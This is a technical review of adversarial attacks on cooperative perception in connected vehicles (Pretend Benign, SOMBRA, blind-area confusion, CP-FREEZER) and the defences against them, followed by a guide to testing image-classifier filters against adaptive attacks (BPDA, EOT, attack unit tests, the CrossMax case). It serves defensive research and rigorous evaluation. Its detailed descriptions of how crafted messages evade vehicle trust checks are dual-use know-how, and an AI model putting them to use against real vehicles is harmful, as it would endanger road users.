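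The formula also requires the share of attackers, which a vehicle entering a new area doesn't know. Fang and colleagues have the vehicle start by trusting all five partners and try smaller subsets after each failure. With one attacker, this took about eight trials spread over the first few frames, and with four it took 59. They assume the share then stays fixed, which is doubtful in traffic, where partners come and go.

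### Where agreement cannot be checked

ROBOSAC's more serious limitation is that it assumes a harmful message will visibly change the detections. Fang and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that they knew of no dangerous attack that changed the output only subtly.

A vehicle can compare its detections with and without its partners' messages and discard messages that change the result too much. This assumes that honest messages change little, but cooperation is useful because partners report objects the vehicle can't see. Suppose a vehicle detects eight cars by itself, and honest partners add two more behind a building. An attacker could instead add two cars that don't exist behind the same building. Both messages keep the original eight boxes and add two, so the comparison gives the same difference, and any threshold accepts both or rejects both. The vehicle most needs its partners' help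 in areas like this, where it has no evidence of its own to check their messages against.

Tao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an attack they call blind-area confusion, which concentrates false evidence where the victim sees poorly and limits that evidence's effect on the victim's output. They tested it in simulation against ROBOSAC and MADE, another defence that checks each frame separately. In the moderate attack, two vehicles were malicious and a quarter of all messages were false. The intense attack raised this to three vehicles and half of all messages.

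| What the vehicle used | AP, moderate attack | AP, intense attack |
|---|---|---|
| All messages, no attack | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| GCP | 75.8 | 70.2 |
| ROBOSAC | 68.7 | 60.1 |
| MADE | 65.6 | 51.9 |
| Its own sensors only | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| All messages, no defence | 55.2 | 35.6 |

Under the intense attack, a vehicle with ROBOSAC did worse than one that ignored its partners' messages. ROBOSAC also ran faster under this attack than under PGD, at 44.6 frames per second instead of 27.1. Tao and colleagues interpret the higher speed as a sign that the attack got past the check, since a vehicle that accepts a bad subset of partners early needs fewer trials.

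Their own defence, GCP, adds evidence from earlier frames. It first compares detections as ROBOSAC does, but gives a disagreement less weight where the receiving vehicle's view is unreliable, so honest partners can report objects hidden from it without penalty. It then traces the doubtful detection boxes back through five earlier frames. A real car moves smoothly, while a false one may jump or have no earlier position. A small network trained on normal motion reconstructs each path, and GCP counts a large reconstruction error or a box with no earlier match against the sender.

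Against the moderate attack, the two checks worked better together than either did alone. Averaged over three ways of timing the attack, the comparison within a frame gave an AP of 69.2, the motion check gave 66.0, and both together gave 76.6. Against PGD, the comparison within a frame reached 77.2 alone, and adding the motion check raised AP only to 77.5. The motion check therefore helps mainly against attacks that exploit blind areas.

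### Attacks that imitate an honest partner

*Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea with an attack that preserves agreement where the victim sees clearly, but hides real objects and invents false ones where it doesn't. Some of its tests used recordings from real vehicles, from the V2V4Real dataset, which the blind-area experiments did not.

On those recordings, the attack reduced AP from 55 to 15, and ROBOSAC made no difference. The attack got past it 98% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD never did. *Pretend Benign* also introduces a stricter check, FLD, which compares features instead of boxes. The attack passed FLD 83% of the time and left AP at 22. In a later test on the same dataset, AP fell less, from 53 to 32, but the attack got past ROBOSAC at a similar rate, 98.5%.

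Earlier versions of this attack required the victim's exact network and up to several seconds of computation per message. In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed both requirements. They prepared the attack on five networks and used it on a sixth, which the attacker could neither inspect nor query. Generating each message took 40 to 56 milliseconds.

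On OPV2V, a simulated dataset, the faster attack got past ROBOSAC every time and lowered AP from 91 to 61. On V2XSet, which simulates realistic noise, AP fell less, from 86 to 77 with ROBOSAC in use. The damage also varied across the five other victim networks on OPV2V, but the attack got past ROBOSAC at least 99.9% of the time on all of them.

ROBOSAC can even make such an attack more damaging. On one network with attention-based fusion, AP under the original Pretend Benign attack was 62 without a defence and 46 with ROBOSAC. This is probably because ROBOSAC fuses messages from only a few partners. If it accepts the attacker and leaves out honest partners, it discards evidence that would have diluted the false message.

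In the main tests of the faster attack, the attacker could read the features that the other vehicles shared, and the success rate against FLD was 97.6%. The rate fell to 37.3% when the attacker had only his own observations and the vehicles' positions. Limiting who receives which messages may therefore be a useful defence, although vehicles have to share something to cooperate.

*Pretend Benign* suggests having trusted partners confirm what the vehicle cannot see. This resembles a method in robust statistics that uses one clean sample to choose from a list of estimates. A roadside unit run by the road authority might serve as a trusted partner, but only where it has a view of the blind area.

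### When the network chooses whom to trust

Many newer systems replace the mean with attention, which lets the network give more weight to the most informative vehicle at each position. An attacker can exploit this, just as adversarial patches capture attention in a vision transformer. Wang, Muller and colleagues built an attack called SOMBRA that draws the attention of the victim's network to the false message and makes real objects disappear from its detections.

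SOMBRA had a reported success rate of 99%, both for removing a chosen object and for removing as many as possible. It needed changes less than 1% as strong as those in earlier attacks. The attacker also didn't have to receive messages from the victim's other partners, who may be out of his radio range on the road. He knew the victim's network in these tests, but the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time when it was computed on a different one.

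Their defence, LUCIA, adjusts each partner's attention weight directly, using a trust score based on how consistent that partner's features are with the others'. Suppose an attacker receives 80% of the attention and four other vehicles share the remaining 20%. If the fusion step multiplied each weight by a trust score, 0.05 for the attacker and 1 for the rest, and then rescaled the weights, the attacker's share would fall to 0.04 / 0.24, or 17%. LUCIA doesn't have to discard any messages, so misjudging an honest partner does less harm than in ROBOSAC. The vehicle also needs only one fusion per frame.

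LUCIA stopped about 95% of the attacks on chosen objects and reduced mass removal by more than 90%. A message designed to stay consistent wherever the vehicle can check it might still receive a high trust score. LUCIA appeared in August 2025, two months before Pretend Benign. Lin, Huang and colleagues did not include it in their later comparison.

### Judging partners by their record

A vehicle that keeps a record of its partners can combine weak evidence from many frames. One defence, PRBI, uses the previous frame's result as its reference, so it doesn't have to assume that the vehicle's own detections are sound. It then applies Bayesian inference to estimate which vehicles are malicious. Successive results are very similar in normal driving, but not under PGD and similar attacks. These attacks are an easy test of this check because they aren't designed to keep successive frames alike.

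Hu and colleagues' framework, CP-uniGuard, addresses an attacker who may control several vehicles. Unlike ROBOSAC, it does not require the share of attackers to be known in advance. Lin and colleagues group CP-uniGuard with the defences that use evidence from several frames or from a partner's history.

Their own defence, STTrust, keeps an explicit record of each partner. A message must pass three tests before the vehicle fuses it:

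1. Its features must resemble the vehicle's own where both detect something, and the two sets of detections must overlap at least slightly.
2. Its detections must overlap well with the same partner's previous ones, after a correction for motion. An overlap of at least 0.45 is good, one of 0.30 or less is a serious anomaly, and anything in between is a mild one.
3. The partner must have a trust score of at least 0.8 and not be under suspicion.

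A new partner needs five good frames in a row before the vehicle uses its messages. After that, a mild anomaly lowers trust by 0.1 and a serious one by 0.5, so a single serious anomaly takes a partner from full trust to 0.5 and excludes it. Two mild anomalies in the last 11 observations also put a partner under suspicion until it produces at least four good frames in a row. Near-constant serious anomalies exclude it permanently.

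Against the fast attack on OPV2V, STTrust raised AP from 61 to 88, while ROBOSAC left it at 61. Rejecting exactly the malicious partners would have given an AP of 89. STTrust rejected 95% to 100% of the malicious messages, depending on the version of the attack.

But it accepted only about 70% of the honest messages. Without the record of past behaviour, it accepted 94% to 96% of them but rejected only 39% to 80% of the malicious ones. The long record therefore helps it catch careful attackers, but also makes it keep rejecting messages from honest vehicles because of small irregularities. Losing these honest messages barely lowered AP in these tests, but it could matter when the rejected vehicle is the only one that can see a pedestrian.

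STTrust's perfect result on V2V4Real is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dataset has only two vehicles, the victim and one partner. When the partner is the attacker, ideal filtering leaves the victim with only its own detections, so a defence that rejected every message would score just as well.

The consistency checks also depend on knowing exactly where each vehicle is. With random position errors of 20 centimetres, STTrust accepted only 4.4% of honest messages, and with direction errors of half a degree it accepted almost none. Lin and colleagues argue that little was lost, because with the position errors even ideal filtering reached an AP of only 59, the same as STTrust. But they measured AP at IoU 0.7, which requires very accurate boxes. A box that is 20 centimetres off can still warn a driver about a hidden car, so the honest messages may have been more useful than that score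 suggests.

### Which defences faced an attack designed for them

Each new defence did well against the attacks that defeated earlier ones. Testing against an attacker who knows the new defence gives stronger evidence, but only some designers did this.

| Defence | Evidence it uses | Test against an attack designed for it |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | Agreement with the vehicle's own detections | None by its designers; later attacks got past it in up to 100% of cases |
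| GCP | The same, plus motion over earlier frames | None by its designers; blind-area confusion targets checks of single frames |
| LUCIA | Consistency of features, used to adjust attention | Yes; its designers report over 90% success |
| STTrust | Current agreement, motion and past behaviour | Partly; two modified versions of Pretend Benign |

The attacker in CP-uniGuard knows the whole perception network. This makes the attack stronger, but it doesn't test whether a message optimised to pass CP-uniGuard's own checks would get through. A fair test of PRBI would use an attack that changes the detections gradually from frame to frame.

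Lin and colleagues modified the Pretend Benign attack to make its changes to the features in successive messages more alike, and STTrust still rejected at least 98.5% of the attacks. But STTrust measures the overlap between detections, rather than the similarity of those changes. An attacker who optimised that overlap directly might do better, and Lin and colleagues caution that their result doesn't extend to every attack on consistency over time.

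Another experiment used an attacker who sends false messages only some of the time. STTrust rejected nearly all of them at every frequency tested. When the attacker sent them in one frame in five, AP at IoU 0.7 was 78 with STTrust and 79 without any defence, so discarding honest messages lowered AP slightly more than the attack did. A rare attack can still be dangerous in the frames where it happens, which an average over all frames does not show.

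*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026), a study by several of GCP's designers, already presents an attack designed to defeat the motion checks, planned using information from successive frames. The study reports 47% better evasion of defences for attacks that last several frames, and a speed of 29.9 frames per second, which is fast enough for use on the road.

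### Messages that slow the vehicle down

All these defences try to keep the detections correct. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) described the first attack that instead makes cooperative perception slow. The false message increases the computation needed to process a frame, so even a correct detection can arrive after the car should have braked.

Defences that compare finished detections are poorly suited to stopping false messages that slow computation, because they can't judge a message until that computation finishes. ROBOSAC's repeated trials could make the delay worse. Suppose a false message makes any fusion that includes it ten times slower, so that a trial takes 270 milliseconds instead of 27. With one attacker among five partners and subsets of three, the first trial has a 60% chance of including the attacker, in which case it alone exceeds the 200 milliseconds available.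 A vehicle that kept trying would run an average of 1.5 slow trials before drawing a clean subset, a delay of about 400 milliseconds.

A time limit would contain most of the damage. ROBOSAC computes the vehicle's own detections first, in 17 milliseconds, so it can always fall back on them. It could treat a trial that runs too long as a disagreement and avoid that combination of partners in the next frame. But the attacker would still deprive the vehicle of its partners' help in many frames. STTrust examines messages before fusion, so it could drop a false one before the slow step begins if the message fails one of its consistency tests.

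## Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

Several of the defences for vehicle messages worked until someone designed an attack for them, and image filters have a similar history. A designer can look for such weaknesses before relying on a filter by attacking it in the following order:

1. Restate the attack limit exactly.
2. Run standard attacks until they stop improving.
3. Look for signs that the filter only hides its gradients.
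4. Attack a smoother version of the system, then try the resulting images on the real one.
5. Average over any randomness in the filter.
6. Save the attack images and check them with a separate script.

### How a filter hides its gradients

Gradient masking stops attacks such as PGD from finding harmful images, but those images still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at a machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

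Filters are prone to gradient masking because any hard mask or threshold creates regions where small changes to the input don't affect the result. For example, the filter that discards every value more than 1.0 away from the median of nine features will remove an attacker's four false values if they are 1,000. Changing them to 999 has no effect on the result, so the gradient for each false value is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though all four values would pass at 6.4.

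Medians and sorting cause a different problem, because they can slow down a gradient attack. Suppose the attacker can raise each of the nine clean features by up to 0.5, in steps of 0.2. The median depends only on the middle value, so following its gradient moves one feature per step. Once that feature overtakes another, the other becomes the middle value. Moving the median from 5.0 to 5.5 this way takes nine steps. Following the gradient of the mean moves all nine features together and shifts the median just as far in three steps. A seven-step attack that follows the median's gradient would stop at 5.4, which makes the median look more robust than it is. With thousands of features, the delay can be much longer.

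Many rounds of reweighting, as in ProAttention, can also spoil the gradient, because it becomes a product of many factors and can shrink towards zero or grow very large. If the filter adds random noise, the gradient changes on every run.

### The limit and the standard attacks

For a dense perturbation, the limit applies to each pixel's total change from the original image. If the filter is randomised, testers usually tell the attacker the distribution of the random numbers but not the values drawn on a particular run.

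The standard attacks are AutoAttack and PGD with enough steps to converge. *Obfuscated Gradients* used between 100 and 10,000 steps. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting the attack's success against the perturbation limit. Success should rise with the limit, and at very large limits accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing.

Standard attacks can be too weak to test ensembles, which combine the predictions of several classifiers. Yu, Gao and Xu report in *MORA* that even tests with recent strong attacks considerably overestimate the robustness of these defences.

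### Signs of hidden gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five warning signs:

| Observation | Why it suggests masking |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats a many-step attack | The many-step attack has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Knowing the model should never make an attacker weaker |
| An attack without any limit sometimes fails | The attacker could simply substitute an image of another class |
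| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | The gradient should be the better guide |
| A larger limit does not increase success | Every image allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed |

The k-Winners-Take-All defence, which keeps a layer's largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, shows why gradient-free attacks are worth running. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 18.5% under AutoAttack, but it fell to 7.4% when the evaluation added 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack.

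A defence can show none of the five signs and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that the list misses some cases, although researchers had begun to treat it as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise.

A more active check is to plant a harmful image and see whether the attack finds one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe this unit test for attacks. For each test image, it works as follows:

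1. Generate random variants of the image, some well inside the attack limit and some exactly at it.
2. Keep the defended network up to its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly. Skip the image if this is impossible.
3. Run the original attack on this new two-class network. The variants at the limit are in the other class, so at least one successful attack must exist.
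4. Try a similar number of random changes. If these succeed about as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show anything.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. One attack found a harmful image only 4% of the time, and its code let the network's batch normalisation statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

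Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the attack has to find an image that escapes detection, as the planted images do. In the second, it has to find an image that triggers the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should not pass both. For one published detector, the original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that also imitated the features of an unattacked image scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

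Passing the unit test is necessary but does not show that an evaluation is correct. Two faulty evaluations passed it. One used a sound attack but aimed it away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistake on images it had already misclassified.

### Attacking a smoother version

The next step is to replace the abrupt operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, while still running the real filter to compute the output. *Obfuscated Gradients* calls this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a median, the approximation can be a mean, which cuts the attack from nine steps to three in the nine-feature example.

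If the filter g changes most images only slightly, as a denoiser does, the stand-in can be no filter at all. For a network f, the approximation is

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The attacker filters the image, computes the gradient as if the filtered image were the input, and uses that gradient to update the unfiltered image. Each update is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more updates.

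Alternatively, the attacker can use the smooth version throughout the attack and then transfer the images to the real system. *Obfuscated Gradients* found this much less effective than BPDA on one defence and completely ineffective on another. Transfer worked well in other cases, so a tester should try both methods. If the system includes a detector, the attack's objective also has to reward avoiding it, as in the attack on feature distance.

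### Averaging over randomness

If a filter adds random noise or shifts the image at random, the attacker should follow the average gradient over many random draws. This method, expectation over transformation (EOT), uses

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇f(tⱼ(x)),

where t is a random change and t₁ to t_k are k draws of it.

Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and the randomness adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, and a single draw gives the right sign 63% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.3 and gives the right sign more than 99.9% of the time, but each step takes 100 times as much computation.

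The tester also has to average over repeated runs when measuring success, because the same attacked image may fool the system on one run and not on the next. An image that fools the system 30% of the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tries, and a camera running at 30 frames per second gives the attacker ten tries in a third of a second.

### The CrossMax defence

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that combines many of these features. The defence makes four copies of each CIFAR image at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, adds random noise and small random shifts, and gives the stack to one network. A small classifier attached to each of several layers predicts the class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the predictions.

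The idea came from an experiment on a ResNet152, a deep convolutional network. When an attack made its last layer classify a dog as a car, most earlier layers still classified it as a dog. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected nearby layers. If an attack changes the classification at only a few layers, a robust combination of all the layers should still be correct.

CrossMax has three steps:

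1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score, so that no layer can dominate through large numbers.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score any layer gives that class, so that a class has to do well across many layers.
3. For each class, take the median over the layers, or the k-th highest score when the layers differ in quality.

In this invented example, the image shows a cat and an attack has taken over layer 5. Each cell gives the original score and the score after the two subtractions.

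| Layer | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 → 0 | 2 → −1 | 1 → −3 |
| 2 | 5 → 0 | 3 → −1 | 1 → −4 |
| 3 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → −4 |
| 4 | 3 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → −2 |
| 5 (attacked) | 0 → −20 | 0 → −19 | 20 → 0 |
| Mean of original scores | 3.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The plain mean chooses "car" because of one layer, while CrossMax chooses "cat".

The example also shows how the rule hides gradients. In layers 1 to 4, "cat" has the highest score, so subtracting the highest score leaves 0. Small changes to the image don't alter the final "cat" score, so its gradient is zero. The final "car" score comes from layer 1 alone. If the attacker raises layer 1's "car" score above −2, layer 4 supplies the median instead and the gradient changes abruptly. With a plain mean, following the gradient would push all five layers towards "car" at once.

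### The claim and the evidence for it

Without adversarial training, the strongest version of the defence reached 71.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 against perturbations of up to 8/255, using AutoAttack's version for randomised models. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared these figures with the leaderboard's best at the time, 73.7% and 42.7%. The CIFAR-10 result came from 128 images, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points.

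They measured robust accuracy by running the attacked images through the network again. For the strongest CIFAR-100 version, accuracy was 37.3% at the end of the attack and 48.2% on the second run, probably because fresh noise undid some of the attacks. The higher figure overstates robustness if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave two reasons to believe that the robustness was real. First, attacks on their network produced changes that people could recognise, such as an extra edge that divided a pear into two apples, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce changes that look like noise. Second, when they replaced the third step of CrossMax with a mean in a CIFAR-100 network that had received light adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that it would have fallen further if the robustness had come from accidental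 gradient masking. But the test left the noise and random shifts in place, and these can hide gradients on their own. The light adversarial training may also have provided some real robustness.

The evidence that different layers fail separately was also incomplete, because it came from attacks that targeted one layer at a time. Those attacks did not show whether a single change to the image could fool most layers at once.

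### The independent evaluation and its correction

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attacked a version of the defence on 100 test images from each dataset. They first ran the unit test on the original evaluation. The attack behind the published figures found a harmful image only 60% of the time, even though one was certain to exist in every case.

Their own attack removed these obstacles. While computing the attack, they replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, which gave every layer a useful gradient. They averaged over the random noise and shifts to make the direction of each step more reliable, and refined the result over repeated rounds. They then tested the finished images on the complete defence, including CrossMax. In the corrected results, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 10.9% under their attack. On CIFAR-100, it was 47.9% and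 13.6%.

The first published version had reported accuracy near zero, partly because of a programming error. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes finding the error in December 2024, when he examined the attackers' code because his own attempt to reproduce the attack had given inconsistent results. Each round of PGD correctly limited its changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 8n/255 after n rounds. Fort measured changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. With the default 20 rounds, they could reach 160/255, more than half the pixel range. The attackers acknowledged the mistake within days.

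A separate script can catch this kind of error. It loads the original images and the saved attack images, computes the largest change to any pixel, and runs the complete defence with new random numbers. It should share no code with the attack, because if the attack measures changes from the wrong starting image, a script that reuses its code could make the same mistake and report that the changes are within the limit. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues added such a check to their corrected evaluation.

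| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, original claim for the strongest version | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Defence, version evaluated independently, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| The same version, corrected adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Best adversarially trained network on RobustBench | 73.7% | 42.7% |

The correction did not change the main conclusion. With 100 images, the standard errors of the two corrected figures are 3.1 and 3.4 points, far too small to explain falls of 51 and 34 points. The defence has some value, because an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero at this limit, but a program that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would be right 10% of the time under any attack.

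Fort objects that the attackers used a demonstration version of the defence. With a stronger version that combines predictions from all 54 layers of a ResNet152, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under properly limited attacks. Unless the true figure is much higher than 20%, the defence still falls well short of its original 48%.

He also questions whether every successful attack should count as an error. In a lecture, he showed two attacked images with a short list of possible labels, and most of the audience chose the network's wrong answer. A change of 8/255 may sometimes alter what people see in a tiny image, but two images are not enough to estimate how often this happens. His objection to counting every successful attack as an error also applies to the accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

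### The baseline a filter must beat

Adversarial training is the natural baseline for dense perturbations because its results have changed little under stronger attacks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran up to 17 attacks on leading CIFAR-10 networks and measured robust accuracy less than one percentage point below AutoAttack's figure.

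In April 2026, the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the best had 42.67% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. These are large networks, and the CIFAR-10 leader trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, so a small filtered network needs to be compared with networks of its own size. The best network of the ResNet-18 type had 58.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

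If a filter modifies an adversarially trained network, the fairest comparison is with the same network without the filter. The leaderboard contains several such pairs. MeanSparse replaces feature values close to their average with that average, which creates flat regions. A "neural ODE" block evolves the features with a differential equation that draws them towards stable points.

| Filter and dataset | Robust accuracy without filter | With filter, AutoAttack | With filter, better attack |
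|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four filters appeared to help under AutoAttack, but none did under a stronger attack. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was PGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE block, adding adversarial images computed on the network without the block was enough. These results give no evidence that the filters add robustness, though differences of less than one point may reflect the choice of attack, since the unfiltered networks did not always face an equally tailored one.

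The leaderboard figures don't apply to patch attacks, so evaluators should compare a patch filter with the unfiltered network under the same attack, and with a certified masking method for the same patch size.

### Checking a published claim

A reader can check most of the following without running any code:

- **Limit:** Does the paper state what the attacker can change and what he knows, and did anyone measure the saved images against that limit?
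- **Attack:** Did at least one attack target the filter itself, through a smooth stand-in, transferred images or an objective that includes the detector?
- **Effort:** Did the attack run until it stopped improving, and does its success rise with the limit?
- **Unit test:** Can the attack find a planted harmful image at least 95% of the time?
- **Randomness:** Did the attacker average over random draws, and how does the paper score an image that succeeds only sometimes?
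- **Sample:** How many images did the evaluation use? With 100 images, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.
- **Baseline:** Is the filtered network better than the same network without the filter, and than an adversarially trained network of similar size? What does the filter do to clean accuracy?

A certificate makes much of this list unnecessary, because a valid proof holds regardless of how the filter affects gradients. The reader has to check that the program matches the proof and that the proof covers the relevant kind and size of change. Some certificates guarantee only an alarm, and some can be checked only with the true label.

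In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues add that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk if users expect more than the proof provides.
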